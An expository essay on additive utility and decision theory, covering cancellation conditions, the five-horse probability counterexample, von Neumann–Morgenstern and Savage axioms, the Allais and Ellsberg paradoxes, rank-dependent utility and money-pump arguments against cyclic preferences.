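Many choices have both smooth and discrete coordinates. A patient choosing a treatment may care about money and years of life, which can vary smoothly, and about states of health, which usually can't. Gonzales proves in *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* that two smooth coordinates can be enough for an additive representation. If money and years satisfy unrestricted solvability and the Thomsen condition, and the whole ranking satisfies coordinate independence and the Archimedean condition, then a sum of utilities, one for each coordinate, represents the ranking.

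The proof first constructs an additive utility for money and years. For each state of health, it then finds the amount of money that exactly makes up for that state, and assigns the state the value of that money. Coordinate independence keeps this value the same whatever else the patient has. The Thomsen condition is again redundant if a third coordinate also satisfies unrestricted solvability, but the mere existence of a third coordinate is not enough. In *Additive Utility Without Solvability on All Components*, Gonzales constructs a ranking with two smooth coordinates and a third that has only two values. This ranking satisfies independence but violates the Thomsen condition.

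Having only one smooth coordinate is not enough. In a counterexample from Gonzales, restated here with phones, an agent has one of four phones and some amount of money, possibly negative. Each unit of money adds 1 point, and the three worse phones add 0, 2 and 4 points. The best phone adds between 6 and 6.5 points, depending on how much money the agent has, and the pattern repeats every 2 units of money. It adds 6 points when the agent has 0 units, 6.125 at 0.5, 6.5 at 1, and 6 again at 2.

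This agent satisfies independence, the Archimedean condition and the Thomsen condition. Tests of the Thomsen condition compare the best phone's value only at amounts of money 2 or 4 apart, where the pattern looks the same. Three longer-range indifferences give it away:

- No money with the best phone is as good as 2 with the third phone.
- 2 with the cheapest phone is as good as no money with the second.
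- 0.5 with the second phone is as good as 2.5 with the cheapest.

If the score were a sum, these would make 0.5 with the best phone exactly as good as 2.5 with the third, but the scores are 6.625 and 6.5.

Adding a few longer cancellation conditions would not solve the problem in general. Gonzales's *Two Factor Conjoint Measurement With One Solvable Component* gives a family of rankings over two coordinates, one of them solvable. Each ranking satisfies the cancellation conditions up to some order and fails the next, so no fixed order rules out all of them. In one special case, though, independence alone guarantees that a sum can represent the ranking.

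Two smooth coordinates may also fail to guarantee an additive score if their range is too short. Suppose x and y each run from 1 to 2, and a third coordinate is a switch. The agent's score is x + y with the switch off and e^(x+y) − 4 with it on. Within each setting, the ranking is a sum. Across settings, an x + y total of 2 with the switch on matches a total of about 3.39 with it off, and a total of about 2.08 with it on matches 4 with it off. An increase of 0.61 with the switch off is therefore worth the same as an increase of 0.08 with it on. If all three coordinates simply added up, the switch couldn't affect how much x and y are worth. Independence doesn't rule this case out because no two matching bundles from different settings share an amount of x or of y. Gonzales rules out such changes of scale with an extra condition, and with four or more coordinates requires chains of matches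 that link the values of the lumpy coordinates.

If there are no matches between settings, a sum may exist without being unique. Suppose x and y range from 0 to 1, z is 0, 4 or 9, and options are ranked by x + y + z. Replacing 4 and 9 with 3 and 100 leaves every comparison unchanged, because each step in z still exceeds 2, the most that x and y can add together.

These theorems also assume that every combination of values is available. Wakker (1991), in *Additive Representations on Rank-Ordered Sets. I. The Algebraic Approach*, shows that the theory changes when only some combinations are available, such as income streams that never fall from one year to the next.

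### Finite sets and the five-horse race

A ranking of a finite set is additive exactly when it satisfies the cancellation rule for lists of every length. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found this rule in 1959 while studying rankings of events by probability. The logician Dana Scott restated it in terms of linear algebra in 1964.

Fishburn's *Additive measurement* outlines why the rule is sufficient. Each comparison is a linear inequality whose unknowns are the terms of the sum. For example, Anna's preference for (3, 1) over (2, 3) becomes v(3) + w(1) > v(2) + w(3). By a standard theorem on finite systems of linear inequalities, either some numbers satisfy every inequality, or some of the inequalities, repeated as needed, add up to 0 > 0. In the second case, the corresponding list of comparisons breaks the cancellation rule.

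Probability fits the same scheme. Each state of the world is a coordinate with two values, inside the event or outside it, and an event's probability is the sum of the terms for the states inside. Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage derived rankings of events from preferences between bets: an agent finds rain more likely than snow if it would rather get $100 in case of rain than in case of snow. Coordinate independence then means that adding the same state to two events that both lack it never changes their order. De Finetti conjectured that any complete and transitive ranking with this and a few obvious properties matches the order given by some assignment of probabilities. Fishburn reports in *Cancellation Conditions* that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg proved this for up to four states and refuted it for five.

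Imagine a race with five horses, and write 13 for the event that horse 1 or horse 3 wins. A punter ranks all 32 events, from least to most likely, as follows:

∅, 1, 2, 3, 12, 13, 4, 14, 23, 5, 123, 24, 34, 15, 124, 25, 134, 35, 234, 125, 135, 45, 1234, 145, 235, 1235, 245, 345, 1245, 1345, 2345, 12345.

The ranking looks consistent. Adding horses to an event always makes it more likely, and adding the same horse to two events never changes their order. The punter ranks 4 above 13, for instance, and also 24 above 123, 45 above 135 and 245 above 1235. But four of the comparisons can't hold together:

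| Less likely | More likely |
|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | 4 |
| 1 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 or 5 |
| 2 or 5 | 1, 3 or 4 |

Horses 1, 3 and 4 appear twice in each column, and horses 2 and 5 once, so the probabilities in the two columns add up to the same total whatever the horses' chances are. But every row requires the left side to be smaller. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) describes how Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg extended a few comparisons over five states to a full ranking that meets de Finetti's conditions but fits no probabilities.

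Swapping only the two middle events, 25 and 134, makes the ranking fit chances of 4, 10, 11, 16 and 24 in 65 for horses 1 to 5.

For n states, where n is at least five, the number of different comparisons one must allow in a list lies between n − 1 and n + 1. Fishburn conjectured that n − 1 was always enough, but Conder and Slinko refuted this in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture*. So the full set of conditions is finite for any given number of states, but it grows with that number.

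### Equal spacing

Some discrete sets need far less checking. Wakker (1991), in *Additive Representation for Equally Spaced Structures*, considers rankings in which some coordinate has a smallest step, meaning two values of different worth with nothing strictly between them. If restricted solvability also holds and at least two coordinates matter, a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies the Archimedean condition is additive as long as the agent's ranking of the values on each single coordinate does not depend on the others. This is the weak condition that the renter with the two flats could satisfy without an additive ranking.

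A collector of coins and stamps illustrates why restricted solvability is enough here. Suppose one more stamp were better than one more coin. Adding a coin would then improve the collection, but by less than adding a stamp would. Restricted solvability would require some number of added stamps to match the added coin exactly, but there is no whole number between zero and one. The same argument rules out a coin being better than a stamp, so every coin is worth exactly one stamp, and the sum just counts the items.

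Restricted solvability is a severe demand in this setting, though it is a technical assumption elsewhere. The shopper with 2x + 3y fails it, and so does Tom if he can buy only whole items. For Tom, two pieces of cheese score 2, which is between one piece alone (1) and one piece with a loaf (3), but he can't buy part of a loaf to bring one piece up to 2.

Some theorists have preferred equal spacing anyway. *A finitistic axiomatization of subjective probability and utility* assumes a finite set of outcomes equally spaced in utility, on the grounds that infinite sets of options are an idealization without a firm foundation until someone shows that choices can be measured so finely.

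### What finitely many choices reveal

When an agent chooses among finitely many options, we can write one inequality for each choice and look for terms that satisfy them all. Anna's choices have no solution, while some other sets of choices have so many that they don't determine the values. For example, if an agent ranks a loaf with cheese above a loaf alone, a loaf above a piece of cheese, and the cheese above nothing, then any sum fits as long as both items have positive value and the loaf is worth more than the cheese. The loaf could be worth 1.01 pieces of cheese or 1,000.

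Narens finds that the sum gets closer to unique as the set of options grows. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* (Fishburn and Roberts, 1988) connects exact uniqueness, apart from the choice of zeros and unit, with having enough indifferences to yield independent equations. Four amounts of bread and four of cheese give eight terms. Fixing two zeros and a unit leaves five unknowns, so determining the sum requires five independent indifferences.

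Missing observations can also make an agent look additive when it isn't. The punter's 32 events give 496 pairs to compare, and the chances out of 65 fit every comparison except the one between 25 and 134. Someone who had seen only the other 495 could mistake the punter for additive.

Adding up values would also reproduce the choices of the official who puts safety strictly first, if the accounts could hold only whole pounds up to a total of £1,000. Each pound could count as 1 and a safe bridge as 1,001, or as a million. Larger accounts would raise the minimum value a safe bridge needs, but no finite set of choices could show that the official would refuse to give up safety for any amount of money.

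## Is expected utility itself an additivity claim?

Expected utility is a sum with one term for each possible state of the world. If a walker thinks there is a 30% chance of rain, the expected utility of leaving the umbrella at home is 0.3 × u(soaked) + 0.7 × u(dry, with both hands free). The rain term depends only on what happens if it rains, and the other term only on what happens if it doesn't. So anyone who maximizes expected utility satisfies coordinate independence across states.

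The theorems that lead to expected utility go the other way, deriving the sum from axioms, and each has an axiom that supplies this independence. The axiom is lottery independence in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and the sure-thing principle in Leonard Savage's. Expected utility also requires the same utility function in every state, which independence alone doesn't guarantee.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

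Write pA + (1 − p)C for a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, where A and C can themselves be lotteries. Two of the four axioms are completeness and transitivity, applied to lotteries. The other two are:

- Lottery independence: for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C for some p and q strictly between 0 and 1.

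An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four assumptions if and only if some utility function u on outcomes ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Any other such function has the form λu + c, with λ positive. The notation also treats a lottery over lotteries as the same option as the one-stage lottery with the same final chances. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, calls this further assumption the principle of compound lotteries.

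The averaging comes from independence. The traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If she is offered a coin flip between Bangkok and Amsterdam, independence implies that replacing Bangkok with that lottery makes the flip neither better nor worse. She then has a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam. If Cardiff has utility 1 and Amsterdam has utility 0, the flip has utility 3/8, which is the average of Bangkok's 3/4 and Amsterdam's 0. Every lottery over the three cities reduces in this way to some chance of Cardiff, and by independence again she prefers a higher chance to a lower one.

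The general theorem on sums needs coordinates that vary smoothly, so three cities would be far too few for it. Here the probabilities vary smoothly instead. No city ranks between Bangkok and Amsterdam, but some lottery is still exactly as good as Bangkok.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern never listed independence among their axioms. Fishburn and Wakker's *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* traces how it entered the theory unnoticed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern mixed classes of equally good lotteries, where a modern author would mix individual lotteries. This makes sense only if replacing a lottery with an equally good one never changes how good the mixture is. Jacob Marschak and John Nash stated the condition in print in 1950, and Edmond Malinvaud explained its absence in 1952. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had compared mixing utilities with adding masses. Extensive weighing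 supports the claim that objects of equal mass can replace each other on a scale, but Fishburn and Wakker note that the evidence on choices under risk doesn't support independence in the same way.

### Savage's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with probabilities, but Savage started without any in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His options are acts, which assign an outcome to every state of the world. In one of his examples, a businessman is thinking of buying a property just before an election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing.

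The formal sure-thing principle covers more than this. Suppose the payoffs of two tickets depend on which of three horses wins. The first ticket pays $3, $0 or $7, and the second pays $3, $1 or $5. If a bettor prefers the first ticket, the principle requires her to still prefer it when both tickets are changed to pay $4 instead of $3 if the first horse wins. This is coordinate independence with the three horses as coordinates.

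Savage has six further postulates:

- The ranking of acts is complete and transitive.
- The ranking of outcomes is the same in every event that matters.
- Which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize.
- The agent is not indifferent between all outcomes.
- The states divide so finely that changing an act on a small enough event never overturns a strict preference.
- A dominance condition extends the ranking to acts with infinitely many outcomes.

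Savage derives from all seven postulates a single probability for each event and a utility function, unique except for the choice of zero and unit, whose expectation ranks the acts. The postulate about fine division is a structural condition, much like solvability, because an agent who faces only five possible states can violate it and still maximize expected utility.

The probabilities in this theorem cover everything the agent is unsure of. Pawitan and Lee (2021) stress in *On rereading Savage* that anyone who accepts the axioms must treat the chance of Donald Trump's re-election the same way as the chance of heads on a fair coin.

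### From independence to a sum, and from the sum to an average

Fishburn and Wakker sketch how to derive expected utility directly from the theorem on sums when probabilities are known. A die can illustrate the derivation. One option pays £60 with probability 2/3, and the other pays £40 with probability 5/6.

1. Split the options into equally likely states. Here the six faces of the die will do:

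| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £60 with probability 2/3 | £60 | £60 | £60 | £60 | £0 | £0 |
| £40 with probability 5/6 | £40 | £40 | £40 | £40 | £40 | £0 |

2. Apply the sure-thing principle. There are more than two faces, and amounts of money vary smoothly, so independence across faces gives a sum, V₁(x₁) + … + V₆(x₆), where xᵢ is the payment on face i. Up to this point the six terms can be six quite different functions.

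3. Use indifference to swapping. If only the chances matter to the agent, paying x on face 1 and y on face 2 is exactly as good as paying y on face 1 and x on face 2. The other four terms cancel, which leaves V₁(x) + V₂(y) = V₁(y) + V₂(x), or V₁(x) − V₁(y) = V₂(x) − V₂(y). Every gap between two amounts is therefore the same on both faces, and the two functions differ by a constant at most. Setting each term to 0 at £0 removes the constants. One function v now serves all six faces.

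The £60 option then totals 4v(60), and the £40 option totals 5v(40). Dividing by six gives the expected utilities, 2/3 × v(60) and 5/6 × v(40), where each probability is the share of the six faces on which the option pays.

The function derived from a twelve-sided die must agree with v. Every option on the six-sided die can be reproduced on the twelve-sided one by using two faces in place of each one, and additive representations of the same ranking can differ only in their zeros and unit. Continuity extends the result to probabilities that no die can produce exactly.

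So for an agent who cares only about the chances of outcomes, the sure-thing principle and lottery independence are equivalent. Fishburn and Wakker add that the equivalence is less elementary than many had thought, because the proof needs both the equally likely events and continuity.

### When the terms differ from state to state

Without the swapping step, we have only a sum. Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 50% chance of a flood this winter, and a pound is worth three times as much to her after a flood as in a dry winter. She ranks options by 3x + y, where x is the amount she receives after a flood and y is the amount in a dry winter. Her ranking satisfies the sure-thing principle, but she is not indifferent to swapping, because she would rather have £10,000 after a flood than in a dry winter, though she thinks the two equally likely.

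Someone who watched only her choices might conclude that she thinks a flood is 75% likely and values a pound equally whether or not there is a flood, because 0.75x + 0.25y gives the same ranking. Savage's theorem would also assign her that 75%. The probabilities in the theorem are unique only if we assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state.

Her terms are proportional to each other, but if she ranks options by 100√x + y instead, no combination of probabilities and a single utility function fits her ranking. After a flood, going from nothing to £100 is worth as much to her as going from £100 to £400, while in a dry winter the second step is worth three times the first. Expected utility requires an agent's comparisons of gaps between amounts of money to be the same in every state. Wakker (1984), in *Cardinal Coordinate Independence for Expected Utility*, shows that this condition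 is also sufficient under his assumptions when there are finitely many states.

One could sensibly treat £10,000 with a flooded house and £10,000 with a dry one as different outcomes. But Savage's theorem requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, so the homeowner would need preferences about acts that give her a flooded house in a winter without a flood.

### Allais: a column that should cancel

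The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample to expected utility in 1953. Savage restated it with a hundred equally likely tickets:

| | Ticket 1 (1%) | Tickets 2–11 (10%) | Tickets 12–100 (89%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. They also prefer D to C, because 10% and 11% look much alike and the prize in D is five times as large. But A and B have the same 89% column, and so do C and D. In any sum over tickets that column cancels, and both choices come down to the same question about tickets 1 to 11. In terms of expected utility, A ≻ B requires

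0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000) + 0.01 × u($0),

and D ≻ C requires the reverse.

Allais meant this as an argument about rational people. Mongin studied the proceedings of the 1952 Paris conference, where Allais clashed with the American defenders of expected utility, and found that hardly anyone there defended the theory as a description of real behaviour. Savage himself first chose A and D, but after drawing up the tickets he decided he had made a mistake and switched to A and C.

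Certainty isn't essential to such examples. At the same conference, the engineer Morlat proposed one in which every option carries a risk of the guillotine. People who accept a smaller prize to keep the risk at 1% instead of 2% may choose the larger prize when the risks are 49% and 50%. Replacing a 48% chance of 1,000 francs with a 48% chance of death in both options turns the first pair into the second.

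Savage's table is more persuasive than the bare probabilities, but there is reason to distrust that extra persuasiveness. In 1972 Ole Hagen pointed out that D's $2,500,000 could equally go on tickets 91 to 100. The probabilities stay the same, but cancelling what the options share no longer makes the two choices identical. A sum with different terms for different tickets could even fit both A ≻ B and D ≻ C. Mongin concludes that Savage's argument is specious because it depends on a convenient arrangement of the prizes.

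That seems too harsh as a defence of Allais, who thought a rational person chooses according to the objective chances. Someone who does so is indifferent between the two versions of D and can't appeal to the difference between them. Hagen's table does show that Allais's pattern, stated in probabilities, conflicts with the combination of cancellation across tickets and indifference to swapping.

### Ellsberg: no sum at all

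Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example needs no assumption about swapping. An urn holds 90 balls: 30 are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball.

| | Red (30) | Black (?) | Yellow (60 minus black) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet on black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet on black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

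Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. In both cases the bet they prefer has a known chance of winning, 1/3 in the first and 2/3 in the second. The yellow column should cancel. If it does, both choices are between $100 on red and $100 on black, yet these people choose red in the first and black in the second.

Making utility depend on the state does not help. Whatever functions one assigns to the three colours, the preference for red requires V_red(100) + V_black(0) > V_red(0) + V_black(100), and the preference for black or yellow requires the reverse inequality.

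The pattern also rules out the simplest kind of probability ranking. Adding the same horse to two events at least never changed their order for the punter with five horses. But if Ellsberg's chooser prefers to bet on whichever event she finds more likely, adding yellow to both red and black reverses their order. Fishburn and Wakker point out that with only two possible prizes, the sure-thing principle is the same condition as de Finetti's additivity axiom for comparing probabilities.

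### Sums that hold only while the ranking of states stays fixed

Giving up independence across states needn't mean giving up sums altogether. Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982, keeps a restricted version. List an option's outcomes from worst to best as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and let pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or better. The option's value is

u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

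The agent counts the worst outcome in full and then adds each improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much. r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives uncertain improvements less weight than expected utility does. The philosopher Lara Buchak calls this risk-weighted expected utility and defends such preferences as rational in *Risk and Rationality* (2013).

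With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for $0, $500,000 and $2,500,000, Allais's options get these values:

- A: 1
- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

So the agent prefers A to B and D to C. Rewriting the values as weighted sums over tickets shows how this happens:

| Weight in the choice between | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
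| A and B | 0.0199 | 0.0100 | 0.9701 |
| C and D | 0.0021 | 0.0100 | 0.9879 |

The 89% column still cancels within each choice, but changing its outcome from $500,000 to $0 also changes the weight of ticket 1. In the choice between A and B, ticket 1 has the worst outcome, and its weight is almost twice its probability. In the choice between C and D, tickets 12 to 100 have the worst outcome, and the weight of ticket 1 is about a fifth of its probability.

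Two options rank the states alike, or are "comonotonic", if no state is better than another under one option and worse under the other. A and B do, as do C and D. B and C don't, since ticket 1 pays less than ticket 12 under B and more under C. Among options that rank the states in the same order, the weights are fixed, the value is a sum, and the sure-thing principle holds. *The sure-thing principle and the comonotonic sure-thing principle* (Wakker 1996) proves that the two theories differ exactly in this restriction, with expected utility satisfying the principle for all options and rank-dependent utility satisfying it only among comonotonic ones.

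With two states, such as heads and tails, the possible pairs of payments fill a square. The diagonal, where heads and tails pay the same, cuts it into two triangles. A rank-dependent agent values pairs by one sum in the triangle where heads pays more and by another in the triangle where tails pays more, so Wakker had to work out the theory of sums for sets that contain only some of the possible combinations of payments. His list of people who had proposed rank-dependent models by 1991 includes Allais.

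David Schmeidler's version handles Ellsberg's urn by giving events weights directly, and these weights don't have to add up. For example, red could have weight 1/3, black 1/6, red or yellow 1/2, and black or yellow 2/3. If winning nothing has utility 0, each bet is worth its event's weight times the utility of $100. Adding yellow to black raises the weight by 1/2, because the chance of winning becomes known, but adding yellow to red raises it by only 1/6.

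### Can outcomes that never occur together complement each other?

If people may care how wine goes with fish, they might also care how one possible outcome goes with another. The economist Paul Samuelson was well placed to raise this objection, because he had worked out in his 1940 dissertation that utility is a sum over three or more goods exactly when the trade-off between any two doesn't depend on the others. According to *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), he at first saw expected utility as a convenient approximation, like additive utility over goods. *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (Moscati 2016) describes him as a severe critic of expected utility in the spring of 1950, but by 1952 he was defending it.

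Letters from Savage helped change his mind. In one, Savage wrote that any sane person prefers one action to another if its consequence is never worse and is better in some possible event. If consequences are final outcomes, this principle doesn't imply expected utility, because the rank-dependent agent with r(p) = p² also obeys it. It amounts to lottery independence only if the consequences may themselves be lotteries.

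In *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom* (1952), Samuelson says that "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'", a phrase von Neumann and Morgenstern had already used, led him to accept the independence axiom. A left shoe is worth more to someone who also gets the right one, because she can wear the pair. But a coin flip that gives her a left shoe on heads and a right shoe on tails never gives her both. So, Samuelson argued, what she gets on tails can't change how useful the shoe she gets on heads is, and the reason for doubting that utilities add across goods doesn't apply to states.

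Peter Diamond's 1967 example tests this. An official has one dose of a medicine and two patients, Ann and Ben, who need it equally, and is indifferent between treating Ann and treating Ben.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Treat Ann | Ann gets the dose | Ann gets the dose |
| Flip a coin for it | Ann gets the dose | Ben gets the dose |

The heads column is the same in both rows, and the official is indifferent between the outcomes in the tails column, so independence requires the official to be indifferent between the rows. Yet many people would flip the coin, because it gives Ben a fair chance. What Ben would have got on tails affects how good it is that Ann gets the dose on heads, even though, as Samuelson said, Ann's treatment on heads and Ben's on tails never occur together.

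Defenders of independence can answer that the table describes the outcomes incompletely. *Money-Pump Arguments* defines a final outcome as a description of the world that covers everything the agent cares about. If the official cares about fairness, "Ann gets the dose after a fair draw" and "Ann gets the dose without one" are different outcomes, so the two options no longer have the same outcome on heads. This is a good answer to Diamond, because Ben really is passed over without a chance when there is no draw.

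Redescribing outcomes this way also creates two problems. First, Allais's example would no longer violate independence either, if winning nothing after turning down a certain $500,000 is a worse outcome than merely winning nothing. Without some limit on which differences between outcomes count, the axiom would rule out no choices. Second, Savage's theorem needs acts that combine outcomes and states in every way, but an act that involves no draw can't result in "Ann gets the dose after a fair draw."

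Buchak's case is harder to answer in this way, because her agent needn't feel regret or care about fairness. Winning nothing can be the same outcome to him wherever it occurs. He cares about the spread of an option's outcomes: how bad the worst is, how good the best is, and how likely he is to do better than the minimum. An expected utility maximizer would choose a certain £45 over a coin flip between £0 and £100 only if the second £50 were worth less to him than the first. Stefánsson distinguishes this attitude to quantities of money from an independent attitude to risks and chances. With r(p) = p², an agent who values every pound equally would take the £45, since the flip is worth only £25 to him.

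The best reply on Samuelson's side is that the agent's choice matters only if one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up. On tickets 12 to 100, she gets the same from A as from B, and the same from C as from D. On tickets 1 to 11, she gets the same from A as from C, and the same from B as from D. An agent who picks A and D therefore lets the prizes on tickets her choice can't affect decide what she takes on the tickets it can. Also, only one ticket will come up, so she will never have the whole spread of prizes.

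Allais objected in Paris that Samuelson inferred what to prefer before the draw from what one would prefer after part of it, when some of the possibilities have already been ruled out. Before the draw, the agent is choosing a whole prospect, and the parts of a prospect can complement each other even if the outcomes can't.

Samuelson's point removes the usual reason for interaction, which is that people use goods together. To get independence from it, one must also assume that an option has no value beyond what its outcomes are worth state by state, which Buchak and Allais deny. An argument that doesn't assume this would have to show that agents lose by violating independence, as the money pump arguments for lottery independence try to do.

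### What the theorem leaves open

An agent who accepts all of these axioms maximizes the expectation of a utility function. This expectation is a sum over states, and utility is assigned to each outcome as a whole. An outcome may be a basket of goods, a distribution of happiness among several people, or a history lasting fifty years, and the axioms don't restrict how its utility depends on its parts.

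*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone who cares about the pleasure of four friends, himself included, and prefers that they have equal amounts. He ranks (2, 2, 2, 2) above (2, 2, 2, 8), but (8, 8, 8, 8) above (8, 8, 8, 2). Whether 8 is better than 2 for the fourth friend depends on the other three, so no sum of separate values for each person's pleasure can represent his ranking. He can still assign a utility to each list as a whole and maximize expected utility.

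An expected utility maximizer whose utility is a sum over goods must also be indifferent between a coin flip that gives two goods together or neither and a coin flip that gives exactly one of them. If the goods have utilities a and b, and having neither has utility 0, both flips are worth (a + b)/2. But a person offered a left shoe and a right shoe prefers the flip for both or neither, and a person offered two copies of the same novel prefers to be sure of one. Someone who wants a good holiday at least every other year would rather have exactly one good holiday in the next two years than flip a coin for two or none. None of these preferences violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

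## Does the money pump against cyclic preferences need money to be additive?

The money pump against cyclic preferences doesn't need money to be additive, because one payment is enough. The dean in the first money pump collected three fees, but the argument doesn't have to depend on their total.

### The pump, offer by offer

In an example from *Money-Pump Arguments*, Nora takes one, two or three lumps of sugar in her coffee. She can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and when two cups taste the same, she prefers the one with less sugar. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. If A, B and C are cups with one, two and three lumps, her preferences are A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

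An agent who looks ahead can escape the simplest pump. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, designed one that works on an agent who knows every offer in advance. Nora holds A, and a trader announces three offers, which stop as soon as she accepts one:

1. Pay a cent and keep A. Call this result A⁻.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

Nora works backwards from the last offer:

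| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses, she ends up with | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | A | accept, since C ≻ A |
| 2 | B | C | accept, since B ≻ C |
| 1 | A⁻ | B | accept, if A⁻ ≻ B |

So she pays a cent for the cup she already had, although she could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call this the Upfront Money Pump because she pays at the first offer.

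Working backwards here doesn't require Nora to trust her own rationality at points she could reach only by a mistake, a demanding assumption that such reasoning often needs. Suppose it were rational for her to refuse the first two offers. She would then expect to take C at the third, so refusing the second would mean choosing C over B, which is irrational for her. If refusing the first offer is rational, then, she must take B at the second. But then refusing the first means choosing B over A⁻, and she prefers A⁻. So she can't rationally refuse the first offer.

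### How small a payment will do

The argument's only assumption about money is that A⁻ ≻ B. Gustafsson calls A⁻ a souring of A, meaning an option that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. That respect could be money, but the trader could also let the coffee cool slightly. Even in a cycle of a hundred options, the trader would need to sour only the one the agent starts with.

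A principle Gustafsson calls Unidimensional Continuity of Preference guarantees a suitable souring. If X ≻ Y, there is some souring X⁻ of X with X ≻ X⁻ ≻ Y. Anyone who prefers X to Y does so by some margin, so X can be made slightly worse and still be preferred to Y. Like restricted solvability, this principle assumes that the set of options is rich enough, but it is much weaker because the souring only has to fall between X and Y and doesn't have to match anything exactly.

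The principle can fail when everything the agent cares about comes in whole units. If an agent cares only about whole cents, nothing lies between five cents and four. In such cases, Gustafsson suggests a lottery that gives X with probability p and X⁻ otherwise, with p below 1 but high enough that the agent still prefers the lottery to Y. The trader is then paid only some of the time but risks nothing.

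Strict priorities are more troublesome. Suppose Nora always puts money first and considers sugar only when cups have the same price. Her preferences among those cups are still cyclic, but she would refuse any fee, and any chance of a fee. The trader would have to find something she cares about even less than sugar, such as a chip in the cup. If nothing like that exists, the pump can't start. Gustafsson excludes such preferences by treating the continuity principle as a requirement of rationality in its own right. That may be reasonable, but avoiding waste can't justify it, because Nora wastes nothing.

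The argument has other premises, and none of them adds up values:

- The agent stays rational, and trusts herself to, at every point she can reach without an irrational choice.
- A rational agent who knows the whole set-up does not pay for what she could have kept for free.
- Only the options still open at a point bear on what it is rational to choose there (decision-tree separability).
- If some preferences would force an agent into irrationality in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, however unlikely that one is.
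- The pump is possible for the preferences in question.

The last premise can fail. Suppose someone prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home, because staying home when they could go mountaineering would be cowardly. No trader can offer "home, when the only alternative was Rome" as an alternative to mountaineering. Gustafsson replies that what this person may reasonably care about is the cowardice. If so, the options are staying home as a coward and staying home without being one, and a trader could in principle offer the second as an alternative to mountaineering.

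The argument concludes only that cyclic preferences are irrational. It doesn't follow that anyone who avoids money pumps has a consistent ranking. *On money pumps* (2001) shows that behaviour can satisfy none of the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps.

### Losing a million dollars, a cent at a time

Some critics object that the agent in a money pump may lose almost nothing. Gustafsson answers that paying any amount for something she could have kept for free is enough to show irrationality. That isn't enough to support a forecast about AI, because according to AI Impacts, a system that stands to lose only a cent has little reason to change.

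Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also describe a pump that takes more than a million dollars from an agent. The last offer is C for 1 cent, the one before it is B for 2 cents, the one before that is A for 3 cents, and so on back to the first offer, which is A for $1,000,000.02. Each offer gives the agent something she prefers to what she would end up with by refusing, for one cent more. Reasoning backwards from the last offer, she accepts the first.

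This needs a new premise, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz state: whatever the options cost her, she still prefers each one to the next in the cycle when it costs a cent more than the next. Her ranking of the cups must therefore not depend on how much money she has left, which is coordinate independence with cups and money as the coordinates.

Suppose Nora's cycle holds only while neither option costs her more than 9 cents. If either costs more, she takes the cheaper one. She refuses C for 10 cents, and every more expensive offer before it, because she expects to get A for 9. She then accepts A, because she would otherwise get B for 8, so the trader gets only 9 cents. The trader can get another 9 cents tomorrow if her limit applies to each day's spending, but not if it depends on her total wealth.

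Separability of this kind is still weaker than additivity. Nora might pay up to $5 for each step round the cycle when rich and only a cent when poor. Her preferences are cyclic, so no sum can represent them. The premise also doesn't need to fix the fee at one cent. If her preferences stay cyclic at every level of wealth down to a million dollars below her present one, and don't jump as the amount of money changes, then she would pay the same small fee for every step throughout that range.

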